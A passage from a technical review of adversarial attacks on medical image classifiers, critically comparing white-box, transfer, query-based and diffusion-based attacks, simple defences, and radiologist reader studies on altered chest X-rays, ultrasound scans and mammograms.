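FGSM and PGD barely affected two of the atelectasis classifiers. PGD lowered the ResNet's AUROC by 0.011 and the EfficientNet's by 0.015. Both attacks are white-box and the networks were undefended, and Ma and colleagues had reduced a chest X-ray classifier to 0% accuracy with PGD at a budget of 1/255. PGD also did less damage than FGSM in three of the six rows, the same anomaly as in the breast results. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and should succeed on nearly every image, yet the ResNet's AUROC stayed at 0.69.

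A small budget could explain a weak PGD, but the image measures make this unlikely. The values below are averages over both tasks.

| Attack | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.516 | 0.805 | 145.6 |
| PGD | 0.812 | 0.608 | 86.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.849 | 0.240 | 62.6 |
| Text-guided diffusion | 0.908 | 0.167 | 51.2 |

FGSM changed the X-rays so much that the noise is obvious in the published examples. Adversarial noise that strong should have lowered the ResNet's AUROC by far more than 0.02. The methods and results sections omit the dataset's name, the number of test images, and the budgets and step counts of the pixel-space attacks. As with Prompt2Perturb, the diffusion attack looks better partly because the attacks it is compared with are so weak.

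The AUROC values also show that the diffusion attack often failed. If it had flipped every correct atelectasis prediction and left the existing errors alone, every diseased X-ray would score below 0.5 and every healthy one above it, and AUROC would be 0. If we ignore how the classifier ranks images on the same side of the threshold, AUROC equals 1 minus the average of the error rates on diseased and healthy images. By this rough estimate, the DenseNet got about 61% of the attacked images wrong and the ResNet about 44%. Prompt2Perturb flipped at least 93% of the correct predictions in most of its tests on these two types of network.

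Pal and colleagues define a success criterion but do not report a success rate. They write that they kept the successful images for later evaluation, so it is unclear which images the AUROC covers. If it covered only the successful atelectasis images, it would be 0, because by their definition every such image has a prediction on the wrong side of 0.5. Presumably, either the figures include failed attempts or some predictions changed back before the final measurement.

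When the classifier predicts 15 findings, an attack counts as successful only if the classifier misses every finding that was originally present. Each finding has its own threshold. The other predictions can change, so a successful attack may replace one predicted disease with another. In one example, the diffusion attack changed the prediction from effusion (fluid around the lung) to emphysema, while FGSM and PGD changed it to "No Finding". In three others, the diffusion attack made the classifier predict consolidation, effusion and an enlarged heart on normal X-rays. These errors would have different consequences in a clinic, but AUROC combines them all.

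The classifiers were weak even without an attack. The EfficientNet's AUROC for atelectasis was 0.68, which means it scored the healthy X-ray above the diseased one in about a third of diseased-healthy pairs. A weak classifier probably has many images near its decision boundary, where small changes are enough to flip its predictions.

### Adversarial images from altered reports

*CoRPA* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) presents a black-box method for chest X-rays that uses human-readable text. The method changes the clinical content of radiology reports and uses a generator to produce new X-rays that match, in order to imitate doctors' mistakes, such as overlooking a finding or reporting one that is not there.

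They started from MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection of chest X-rays with written reports, and kept six labels: healthy, cancer, enlarged heart, pleural effusion, pneumonia and pneumothorax (air around the lung). A consultant radiologist took less than an hour to pick out the phrases that point to each label, and the group sorted them into 17 concepts such as "nodule" or "fluid". A program then turned each report into 17 ones and zeros, one digit per concept.

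For each test image, the method alters this list four times, either by swapping concepts within the same disease or by adding a concept from a second disease. A swap might replace "fluid" with "meniscus sign", another indication of an effusion. It then edits the report to match, deleting sentences where necessary and inserting one from another patient's report. A version of Stable Diffusion adapted to chest X-rays then generates an image from the edited text.

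Rafferty and colleagues generated 14,360 images from 3,590 test X-rays and ran seven classifiers on them. The classifiers' mean AUROC fell from between 0.653 and 0.848 on the original X-rays to between 0.524 and 0.547 on the generated images. The average attack success rate was 80.1%, with 47.3% for changes within a disease and 88.2% for added diseases. Success rates for individual classifiers ranged from 76.1% to 82.2%.

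These rates are not comparable with Prompt2Perturb's. Rafferty and colleagues counted every generated image that the classifier got wrong, even though it may also have got some of the original X-rays wrong. When they added a disease, they counted the classifier as correct only if its two highest scores went to the original disease and the new one. Six labels form 15 possible pairs, so a random guess would be wrong 93% of the time.

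The 47.3% is also hard to interpret. Changes within a disease are possible only for the four diseases that have more than one concept, and 53% of the test images for those diseases show an effusion, so a classifier that always predicted "effusion" would be wrong on 47% of them.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that CoRPA generates each X-ray from text alone instead of altering the original patient's image. The classifiers had trained on real X-rays and may have failed simply because these were synthetic. Generating images from the unaltered reports would have measured this effect, but Rafferty and colleagues did not include that control. One would expect AUROC values this close to 0.5 if the classifiers could get very little information from the generated images, whatever the reports said.

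About 80% of the generated images are supposed to show an additional disease, so their correct diagnosis has changed and they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. They can still test whether a classifier detects a second disease.

Rafferty and colleagues compared CoRPA with FGSM, PGD and SimBA, a black-box attack that repeatedly queries the classifier. The three classifiers that did worst against CoRPA were the three most robust to SimBA, and two of them were also among the three most robust to FGSM and PGD. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that standard attacks can miss clinically relevant weaknesses. That may be true, but the success rates for the seven classifiers differ by only six percentage points, and without a control, the ranking may partly reflect how each classifier handles synthetic images.

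### Replications and newer attacks

No independent group seems to have published a replication of Prompt2Perturb. Pal and colleagues applied the idea to another kind of image with a different loss, so their experiment supports the general approach but does not test the breast ultrasound results. Medghalchi presented Prompt2Perturb again in July 2026, as a poster at an event for women in machine learning during the ICML conference.

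Neither experiment compared the text-guided attack with the strongest alternatives. Medghalchi and colleagues included one other diffusion attack, and Pal and colleagues included none, although several were available. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, sorts diffusion attacks on image classifiers into four families and identifies DiffAttack as the first of them. DiffAttack alters an image's latent using the generator's attention, which records how parts of the image relate to one another and to the prompt. One term in its loss disrupts the link between image and prompt, and another preserves the image's layout.

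StealthDiffusion would be a particularly relevant comparison for ultrasound. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) describes it as combining changes to the latent with an extra module, absent from Prompt2Perturb, that keeps the decoded image consistent with the original. Running both methods on the same scans, with a plain reconstruction for reference, would show how much of the remaining difference an attacker could avoid.

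## Experiments in which the attacker lacks the model

Prompt2Perturb and the chest X-ray attack of Pal and colleagues both need the classifier's gradients. An outsider would rarely have the parameters of a commercial classifier, but they might have a similar network of their own, or be able to send images to the classifier and see its outputs.

### Substitute models, scores and decisions

An attacker with a substitute model can run FGSM or PGD on it with the same equations as before, except θ now stands for the substitute's parameters. The attacker does not have to query the target, so the attack's success depends on how well the altered image transfers.

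If the target returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate a gradient by changing one number at a time slightly, as the liver ultrasound attack did with three scanner settings. This takes two queries per number, so one gradient over the pixels of a 224 × 224 image takes 100,352 queries. The text embedding in Prompt2Perturb has 59,136 numbers, so estimating its gradient in all 500 iterations would take about 59 million queries per scan. Practical score-based attacks avoid this by trying random changes and keeping those that lower the correct label's score. SimBA does this pixel by pixel, and the One Pixel Attack on BUSI searched in a similar way.

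When the target returns only its final decision, most small changes to an image leave the label as it was, so the attacker cannot tell whether a change helped. The Boundary Attack therefore starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong. It moves that image towards the original in small steps and keeps only the steps after which the label is still wrong. HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) also estimates the direction of the decision boundary from the classifier's decisions near it, so it needs fewer queries.

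Results on photographs don't carry over directly to a classifier that chooses between benign and malignant. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a large experiment in which untargeted examples transferred easily, but targeted ones rarely produced the intended label on the second network. With only two classes, the two kinds of attack are equivalent, so the difficulty of targeted transfer doesn't protect a breast classifier. High untargeted rates on photographs aren't directly comparable either, because a network with a thousand classes can give 999 wrong labels for each image instead of one.

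### Transfer between medical classifiers

The most informative transfer experiment on medical images is in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020). Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks on three tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease in 88,702 retinal photographs, recognising findings in 112,120 chest X-rays, and detecting cancer spread in 327,680 small images of lymph node tissue. They attacked one network with FGSM and PGD, then tested the altered images on another network that they had not queried when creating the attack.

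The perturbation budget was 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 2.6 grey levels. The researchers chose it as the largest change that still looked subtle to them in all three kinds of image. The table shows the target model's AUROC, averaged over both attacks and both architectures, when the target and substitute models were trained on the same images.

| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
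|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different architectures | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Randomly initialised target, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both randomly initialised, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both randomly initialised, different architectures | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

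On the retinal images, an attack from a network with the target's architecture and the same pretraining on photographs was as damaging as a white-box attack could be. When only the target was pretrained, its AUROC stayed at 0.80 or higher. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks keep some of what they learned from photographs and so end up with similar decision boundaries. In line with this, pretraining increased transfer most on the retinal task, where it also improved accuracy most. It reduced transfer on the lymph node images, where it did not improve accuracy.

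The attacks were weaker when the attacker's substitute model was trained on different data from the target. When a randomly initialised substitute of the same architecture was trained on a separate half of the patients, the target's AUROC under attack rose from 0.44 to 0.56 on the retinal task and from 0.41 to 0.67 on the lymph node task. Both halves came from the same source, so data from another hospital would probably weaken the attacks further.

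Bortsova and colleagues also tested whether noise alone could cause the damage. They shuffled each attack's pixel changes into random positions, which keeps the size of the changes but destroys their pattern. At the chosen budget, the shuffled changes lowered AUROC by at most 0.01.

One of their tests resembles breast ultrasound practice, where networks are pretrained on photographs and then trained on few scans. They trained the target models on a tenth of the data, about 3,900 photographs in the retinal case, and generated the attacks using substitute models trained on ten times as many images from other patients. The pretrained retinal target's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the substitute had the same architecture and to 0.45 when it had a different one. The pretrained X-ray target's AUROC fell much less, from 0.69 to 0.58 and 0.62 respectively.

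The attacks barely lowered the performance of small target networks trained from random initial weights. On the retinal task, however, such a network had an AUROC of only 0.61 before the attack, so it had learned little that an attacker could exploit. The lymph node result is better evidence of resistance, since that target was reasonably accurate and its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.78.

Classifiers trained on BUSI depend heavily on pretraining, so if the link between the benefit of pretraining and attack transfer holds more widely, they should behave more like the retinal networks than the X-ray ones. Three tasks are weak evidence for that prediction. The paper also recommends that developers of security-critical systems consider avoiding pretraining and public data, but on the small retinal dataset, leaving out pretraining lowered the AUROC on clean images from 0.88 to 0.61.

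*Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2022) also traces a weakness to pretraining. It describes universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many different images. These were computed from everyday photographs and fooled classifiers of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. An attacker could therefore do without medical images, but lacking images is a different obstacle from lacking the model.

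### Transfer rates without a baseline

*Beyond Attack Success Rate*, an April 2026 preprint by Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, reports much more transfer. They used three collections of small images (tissue samples, skin lesions and retinal images) and the CheXpert chest X-rays. They tested four convolutional networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3) and three vision transformers (ViT-B/16, DeiT and Swin). They ran seven attacks, including FGSM and PGD, at five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, and tested transfer within each family of networks but not between the two.

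| Success rate | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, lowest and highest dataset | 79.6% to 99.5% | 99.5% to 100% |
| Transfer, lowest and highest dataset | 52.8% to 95.4% | 84.5% to 100% |
| Transfer, lowest and highest pair of networks | 72.0% to 82.4% | 91.1% to 93.4% |

ResNet-50 was the hardest convolutional target and Inception-v3 the easiest. Curl and colleagues conclude that someone with one vision transformer could reliably attack others.

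These rates are probably weak evidence of transfer. The networks had been trained only on photographs, not on the medical tasks. Curl and colleagues counted every image that a network misclassified after the attack, but they do not report how many it misclassified before. Random guessing would misclassify 89% of images with the nine tissue classes, 86% with the seven skin classes and 80% with the five retinal classes.

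Transfer between convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% across a 16-fold increase in the allowed change. If the attacks were causing most of the errors, a much larger change should have caused many more. Errors that predate an attack cannot depend on its size, so they could also explain the paper's main conclusion that success has almost no relation to image similarity.

The strongest transfer result, 92.3%, came from an ensemble attack, which combines gradients from several networks. The other attacks each reached about 81%. Curl and colleagues describe the ensemble attack as using all the substitutes in a family, and the same networks also served as targets. If the ensemble included the target, this was a white-box attack rather than a transfer attack, which would explain why its white-box rate was almost identical at 93.4%.

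### Query attacks on thyroid ultrasound

Ultrasound has its own query-based experiment, though on a different organ and task. In *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) attacked a network that outlines thyroid nodules. The data came from one centre and comprised 17,412 video frames of 192 biopsy-confirmed nodules in 167 patients. They divided the patients so that 140 nodules went to training, 21 to validation and 31 to testing. The target was a U-Net, a standard outlining network, without pretraining. (It is unrelated to the denoising U-Net in Stable Diffusion beyond the shared design.)

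They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient,

Dice = 2 × shared area / (predicted area + correct area),

which is 1 for a perfect outline and 0 for one that misses the nodule completely. Without an attack, the mean was 0.76.

For each nodule, the attacker could send 500 altered versions of one frame and see the network's outline for each. Both attacks generated random changes of a chosen kind and kept the version with the lowest Dice score.

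The speckle attack multiplies the image by noise with roughly the statistics of real speckle, concentrated near the edge of the predicted nodule:

x′ = x · (1 + a · w · r).

Here r is the smoothed noise, w is a weight that peaks near the predicted edge, and a sets the strength. The frequency attack uses a Fourier transform to split the image into wave patterns of different widths. It then randomly shifts the medium-width patterns, which carry much of the tissue texture, and converts the result back into an image.

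| Attack | Mean Dice after attack | Mean fall (95% interval) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle | 0.47 | 0.29 (0.22 to 0.36) | 0.94 |
| Frequency | 0.65 | 0.11 (0.08 to 0.14) | 0.82 |
| SimBA | 0.75 | 0.01 | above 0.99 |

The speckle attack did the most damage, but its effect varied widely, from a fall of 0.04 on one nodule to 0.78 on another. Its high SSIM is weak evidence that the changes were hard to see, because the attack concentrated them around the nodule's edge, where they barely affect SSIM. The largest pixel change averaged 0.27, or 69 grey levels, and no doctor assessed the altered frames.

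Dietrich and McShannon take SimBA's failure as a sign that attacks designed for ultrasound work better than generic ones. But the comparison is lopsided because SimBA tests one pixel at a time, so 500 queries covered at most 500 of the 65,536 pixels. The reported total change implies that it altered about 34 of them. A generic attack that changed the whole image at once would have been a fairer comparison.

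The search also measured Dice against the radiologists' own outlines, which a real attacker would lack. Dietrich and McShannon acknowledge this and call the experiment an oracle-assisted stress test. They suggest that a real attacker could instead try to move the outline away from the network's original one.

### Three defences at the time of use

Dietrich and McShannon then passed the attacked frames through three defences that need no retraining. Randomised preprocessing makes five copies of each frame with slightly different scaling and blur, then averages the network's outputs. Denoising applies a fixed blur, then a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The stochastic ensemble makes five copies with random shifts, scaling, blur, noise and brightness, and gives more weight to outputs that agree with the majority.

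| Defence | Dice, no attack | Dice, speckle attack | Loss recovered | Dice, frequency attack | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | | 0.65 | |
| Randomised preprocessing | 0.76 | 0.55 | 29% | 0.67 | 17% |
| Denoising | 0.76 | 0.57 | 36% | 0.67 | 21% |
| Stochastic ensemble | 0.76 | 0.55 | 28% | 0.66 | 8% |

All three gave a statistically significant improvement against the speckle attack, but even the best left nearly two thirds of the damage. None gave a significant improvement against the frequency attack. With 31 nodules, the experiment had less than a 5% chance of detecting effects as small as those observed, so a small benefit remains possible.

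Denoising left the Dice scores on clean frames unchanged but made the outlines larger. Recall, the share of the nodule inside the outline, rose from 0.76 to 0.81, while precision, the share of the outline that is really nodule, fell from 0.81 to 0.76. The effect was similar on frames with the frequency attack, where recall rose from 0.68 to 0.75 and precision fell from 0.71 to 0.67. The paper counts this as recovering 88% of the lost recall, but most of the gain would probably have appeared without an attack. Against the speckle attack, recall rose by 0.14 and precision also rose slightly, so the filter did undo some of the damage there.

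Dietrich and McShannon made the attacked frames on the undefended network and regard this as realistic because an attacker may not know about a defence. This is true of an attacker who prepares the images on a copy of the undefended network. But if an attacker queries the system in use, its answers reflect both the network and the defence, so the search would adapt to both even if the attacker did not know about the defence. The reported recovery rates are therefore probably higher than they would be against an attacker who queries the system.

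### From thyroid outlines to breast diagnoses

The speckle attack imitates physics that breast and thyroid scans share. The thyroid result is therefore fairly direct evidence that an attacker without the model could disrupt the outlining step in a breast system that outlines the lesion before classifying it. It is uncertain whether the final diagnosis would change, because a classifier may give the same diagnosis even with a poor outline.

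The search's success does not extend to a classifier that returns only a label, because the label shows no progress until it changes. An outline classifies each of 65,536 pixels, so almost every query shows whether the attack is making progress. A malignancy probability gives more feedback than a label but less than an outline, and the same random search could use it in place of the Dice score. The attacker would then need only the original label, not a radiologist's outline, to guide the search.

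The size of the effect does not transfer to classifiers either, because a fall in Dice from 0.76 to 0.47 does not correspond to any particular share of flipped diagnoses. The target was a single network without pretraining, while most breast classifiers are pretrained on photographs. Its images came from one institution, so other scanners were not tested. Classification adds a further difficulty because noise along a lesion's edge alters the margin that radiologists use to judge whether it is malignant.

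### Diffusion edits from yes-or-no answers

A diffusion-based attack can work using only the classifier's predicted label, at least on photographs. *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang and Cullina, CVPR workshop, 2026) describes one such attack, AdvDiffEdit. It adds noise to an image's latent and makes the same one-step estimate of the clean image as Prompt2Perturb. It draws new noise until the classifier mislabels the estimate, then uses further queries to find similar noise that gives an image closer to the original. Finally, the generator removes the noise in many small steps. If the label is then correct again, the method repeats the cycle with less noise. AdvDiffEdit searches over the noise and a text prompt is optional, so it is not text-guided in the way Prompt2Perturb is.

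Wang and Cullina tested it on 1,000 images from ImageNet with ResNet-50 as the target.

| Attack | Queries per image | Success | FID | LPIPS | Transfer to three other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffEdit | about 1,000 | 96.8% | 68.2 | 0.144 | 50.3% to 71.8% |
| HSJA | 5,000 | 92.0% | 115.0 | 0.043 | 5.3% to 10.5% |
| Boundary Attack | 20,000 | 93.0% | 126.0 | 0.052 | 7.0% to 10.0% |

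AdvDiffEdit needed far fewer queries than HSJA, and its images fooled other networks much more often. Ordinary mistakes by those networks cannot explain the higher transfer rates, because the same networks misclassified at most 10.5% of the HSJA images. The HSJA results serve as a baseline for transfer, and Curl and colleagues have no such baseline.

AdvDiffEdit has the best FID, but its LPIPS is about three times as high as that of the two pixel-space attacks, so each image is further from its original. That distance matters more for a breast scan, which has to remain a faithful image of one patient's lesion.

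Most of the attack's success depended on heavy noise. The method's strength setting runs from 0 to 1 and corresponds to the timestep divided by about 1,000. With the final refinement switched on, success was 5.4% when Wang and Cullina capped the strength at 0.3, 30.7% at 0.4, 72.4% at 0.5 and 93.7% at 0.6. If the generator uses Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, the latent at 0.6 keeps only 40% of its original amplitude, and the noise is more than twice as strong as what remains. Prompt2Perturb stays at or below 0.05 on this scale, where such a random search would hardly ever succeed. Prompt2Perturb uses gradients to find the rare small changes that fool the classifier. An attacker without gradients has to make larger changes, which are more likely to alter the scan's correct diagnosis.

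### The missing test in breast ultrasound

A brief search of PubMed and preprints found no test of whether text-guided diffusion attacks transfer between breast ultrasound classifiers, scanners or hospitals. Pal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that pixel-space attacks transfer between chest X-ray networks, but they do not list a transfer test among the contributions for their own attack.

Testing transfer between classifiers would take little extra work, because Medghalchi and colleagues already trained three networks on each dataset. Images made to fool one network could be tested on the other two. As in the white-box experiment, the test would need a control with the text encoder unchanged, so that errors caused by compression do not count as transfer. It should also include only scans that the target network classified correctly beforehand, and report missed cancers and false alarms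 separately.

Prompt2Perturb keeps the successful candidate closest to the original scan, which would complicate a test of whether its attacks transfer to a second network. That candidate has often only just crossed the first network's decision boundary, and the second network's boundary is slightly different, so the candidate may not cross it. A low transfer rate would therefore not rule out better transfer from candidates further past the first network's boundary.

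A more realistic test would follow Bortsova and colleagues and vary architecture, pretraining and training data separately. To test transfer between hospitals, one could train the substitute model on BUSI and the target on BUS-BRA.

Smaller datasets give less precise estimates of the transfer rate. If a target model correctly detects 85% of the cancers and the attacks on half of those images transfer, the 607 malignant images in BUS-BRA would give a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more because some patients have several images. The 53 malignant images in UDIAT would give a margin of about 15 points.

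Scanners are the hardest factor to isolate, because scans from different machines usually show different patients. In *Impact of ultrasound image reconstruction method on breast lesion classification*, Byra, Sznajder and colleagues (2018) offer a partial solution by rebuilding images of the same lesion from raw echo data at several compression levels. An experimenter could train the substitute model on one version and the target on another. This would imitate differences in image processing but not in probes or operators. Capturing those would require scanning the same women on more than one machine.

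## Whether the altered images keep their diagnosis

An attack proves a classifier wrong only if the original diagnosis is still correct for the altered scan. Researchers can check this by asking readers, the doctors who interpret images in a study, to diagnose the altered scans. A few studies have done this. Others asked readers whether the images looked real or had been altered, but those answers don't show whether the classifier made a mistake or the alteration changed the correct diagnosis.

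### A smooth margin that becomes irregular

Suppose a scan shows a fibroadenoma, a common benign lump, as an oval with a smooth margin, and a classifier correctly labels it benign. An attack then makes the margin irregular, and the classifier labels the altered scan malignant. The altered scan can look entirely real, since many real lesions have irregular margins. A competent radiologist may be unable to tell that it was altered, but would now suspect cancer and recommend a biopsy. The malignant label is therefore not a mistake about the altered image, because it matches the radiologist's judgment.

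The patient's lump is still benign, so the altered scan counts as a successful attack when the classifier is scored against the biopsy result. The tampering could also do real harm by sending a healthy woman for a biopsy, but a better classifier would not prevent that. Adversarial training on this scan with its original benign label would even teach the network to ignore irregular margins, which are among the main signs of cancer.

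An altered scan may look artificial and still keep its diagnosis. Most readers might notice the grain added by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), but they could still see a smooth oval mass and call it benign. If the classifier calls that scan malignant, the classifier is wrong. Looking realistic doesn't guarantee that an image has kept its diagnosis, because an alteration can change the diagnosis without making the image look fake.

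In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) point out that when an attack leaves the visible signs of disease alone, a radiologist checking the classifier's answer can see that it does not match the image. When the attack changes those signs, it may mislead both the radiologist and the classifier. Attacks that change the signs may therefore be the most dangerous to a patient whose scan a doctor also reads, even though they reveal the least about the classifier's weaknesses.

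### Prompt2Perturb without radiologists

The main Prompt2Perturb paper reports no assessment by radiologists, although several of its claims need one. Medghalchi and colleagues write that clinical terms in the text input ensure that the images keep their "clinical accuracy and realism". They say the attack changes the classifier's labels "despite preserved image semantics", meaning that the scans still show the same thing. They also describe the images as "more clinically natural and harder to detect" than those of earlier attacks. They had called the images only "more natural" in the preprint, and added "clinically" for the conference version without adding an assessment by clinicians.

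The good LPIPS and FID values do not show whether a radiologist would notice the changes or give the same diagnosis.

The altered images may not keep their diagnosis, because the attack uses early timesteps, which control edges and texture. Changes to a lesion's margin or internal texture are among the most likely to alter a diagnosis.

When Medghalchi and colleagues attacked a scan without the noise penalty, the altered image had streaks that they say may "obscure finer structural details". Removing the penalty barely changed the success rate, so such damage can't be detected from the success rate.

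The missing assessment matters more if the attack often changes the diagnosis. On BUSI with ResNet34, the attack fooled the classifier on 97% of the scans. If a tenth of those scans had also lost their original diagnosis, the attack would have exposed a classifier error on about 87% of all scans, or about 73% if a quarter had lost it.

### A clinician's assessment of chest X-rays

Pal and colleagues asked a clinician to assess their altered chest X-rays. The clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the atelectasis experiment and 73.8% in the experiment with 15 findings. The abstract gives both figures, but the results section discusses only the 95.9%, as if it covered all the images.

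Pal and colleagues refer to a single clinician. They call the evaluation initial and recommend repeating it with several radiologists and measuring their agreement. The abstract and results give percentages but not the number of images. A result of 95.9% requires at least 49 images (47 unchanged), and 73.8% requires at least 42 (31 unchanged). With sets that small, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 86% to 99% and 59% to 85%, respectively. Larger sets would narrow these intervals but would still reflect one person's judgement.

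Some of the changed interpretations may be unrelated to the attack, because doctors do not always give the same diagnosis when they see an image again. A reading that covers 15 findings also has more chances to change than one that covers a single finding, which may explain part of the gap between the two percentages. The clinician could have read some unaltered X-rays twice to measure how often readings change without an attack, but the results include no such control. They also include no clinician assessment of the FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner images, so it is unclear whether the diffusion attack preserves the diagnosis better than visible noise does.

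The 26.2% of images with a changed interpretation matter most for claims about individual X-rays. If every assessed image had fooled the classifier, it would be clearly wrong on about 74 of every 100. The other 26 apparent successes would be in doubt, because the classifier's new answer may fit what the image now shows. Some of these could still be errors, for example if the clinician changed an interpretation from effusion to normal while the classifier reported emphysema.

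The changed interpretations probably explain much less of the fall in AUROC. If a classifier gave the right answer for every altered X-ray, and each changed interpretation reversed the finding under test, the classifier would be wrong on 26.2% of both the diseased and the healthy images when scored against the original labels. Its AUROC would be about 0.74 if we again ignore how it ranks images on the same side of the threshold, so outdated labels alone would lower AUROC by 0.26.

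Pal and colleagues measured larger losses, of 0.33 to 0.35. In practice, a changed interpretation probably affects only one or two of the 15 findings. If it reversed two at random, about 3.5% of the labels would be out of date and the flawless classifier would lose only about 0.035. Genuine classifier errors therefore probably account for most of these losses.

Pal and colleagues acknowledge that SSIM, LPIPS and FID do not directly measure whether an altered image keeps its anatomy and signs of disease. They suggest comparing the altered and original images region by region and having radiologists score them on a structured form.

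### Readers looking for altered mammograms

Zhou and colleagues asked radiologists to spot altered mammograms. They used 4,346 images from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-proven cancer. They trained one GAN to insert cancerous tissue into negative mammograms and another to remove it from positive ones. A classifier had correctly labelled 363 of the test images. Altering these images changed the classifier's output for 251 of them (69.1%), made up of 42 of the 44 cancers and 209 of the 319 negative images.

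Like the attack that made the smooth margin irregular, this one was meant to change the diagnosis, so Zhou and colleagues gave each altered image the opposite label. The classifier's AUROC was 0.94 against these reversed labels, compared with 0.82 on the real mammograms. They took the high value as a sign that the attack fooled the classifier, but it could equally mean that the classifier responded correctly to tissue that the GANs had added or removed. The readers gave no diagnoses, so it is unclear whether a radiologist would have called the inserted tissue cancer.

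The readers were five breast radiologists, four with 7 to 14 years of experience and one in her first year. They first viewed 100 mammograms they knew were real, then another 100 real ones without being told they were real. Next, they labeled 436 images, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. They then trained on 100 examples that showed the original, the altered version and the difference between them. Finally, they judged 440 new images, half of them altered.

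| Reader (experience) | Altered images spotted, before training | After training | Real images recognised, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14 years) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13 years) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12 years) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7 years) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1 year) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Before training, the readers spotted between 29% and 71% of the altered images, with no clear link to experience. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training helped the four more experienced readers with little or no downside. But across all five readers, the share of altered images spotted rose only from 46% to 49%, while the share of real images recognised fell from 83% to 78%, and overall accuracy stayed at 64%. Only Reader 3 clearly improved. Reader 2 spotted more of the altered images mainly because she had become more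 suspicious of every image.

The readers also doubted many authentic mammograms. In the session with 100 real images and no labels, they recognised between 53% and 92% as real. A hospital that relied on staff to spot tampering would therefore get many false alarms.

Resolution may affect how often readers detect altered images, but the evidence is limited. Two of the readers also judged smaller versions of the images (1,024 × 832 pixels instead of 1,728 × 1,408). Before training, Reader 1 spotted 61% of the altered images at the smaller size and 29% at the larger, while Reader 2 spotted 31% and 51%. Published attacks on breast ultrasound use far smaller images, usually 224 × 224 pixels, so these mammogram detection rates may not apply to them.

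HealthExec's *AI could alter images, trick radiologists into misdiagnosing cancer patients* describes an experiment in which researchers altered mammograms with CycleGAN, a type of GAN that learns to convert images from one category to another. Three radiologists rated each image from one to five for suspicious findings and separately rated how likely it was that someone had altered it. At 256 × 256 pixels, the changes did not reduce the radiologists' performance. With separate ratings, a reader can report that an image looks altered and still give the same diagnosis, but asking about tampering may also make readers more cautious in their diagnoses.

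### Wholly synthetic X-rays

A March 2026 study in *Radiology* tested whether radiologists could recognise X-rays that an AI system had generated from scratch. According to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, the 17 participants came from 12 centres in six countries and had up to 40 years of experience. They saw 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. Tordjman (2026) describes three phases. In the first, the radiologists rated the quality of 154 X-rays and gave diagnoses without knowing the study's purpose. Half of these images came from ChatGPT's GPT-4o. The radiologists then learned the purpose and sorted real images from synthetic ones. In the last phase, they did the same with 110 chest X-rays, half of them generated by RoentGen, a diffusion model for such images.

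Seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) realised that the set contained AI-generated images before anyone told them, though this does not show how many of the fakes they recognised. RSNA reports that the researchers had asked them whether they noticed anything unusual, which was a hint. Once informed, the radiologists correctly sorted 75% of the GPT-4o set (95% confidence interval 68% to 81%) and 70% of the RoentGen set (62% to 78%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

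Individual readers' accuracy on the GPT-4o set ranged from 58% to 92%, with no link to years of experience. RSNA also gives a range of 62% to 78% for the RoentGen set, but this matches the abstract's confidence interval for average accuracy, so it probably isn't the range across individual readers.

AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a similar rate for images from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model, but that experiment also used fully synthetic images.

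A wholly synthetic X-ray has no original, so it has no earlier diagnosis to preserve. Researchers can check only whether it looks real and shows the intended disease. The radiologists diagnosed both the real and the synthetic X-rays with about 92% accuracy, according to JUCM, an urgent-care journal. This suggests that the generator produced recognisable findings, but it does not show whether an attack would preserve the findings in a real patient's scan.

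The detection rates do not apply to Prompt2Perturb either. The synthetic X-rays had signs such as overly smooth bones, very straight spines and overly symmetrical lungs. An altered ultrasound scan keeps most of a real patient's anatomy, so it has fewer such large-scale errors. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) also lists uniform grain and unnatural soft-tissue texture. Those clues could be more useful for ultrasound, because Stable Diffusion's decoder replaces some of the real speckle with its own.

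### A measure of plausibility without readers

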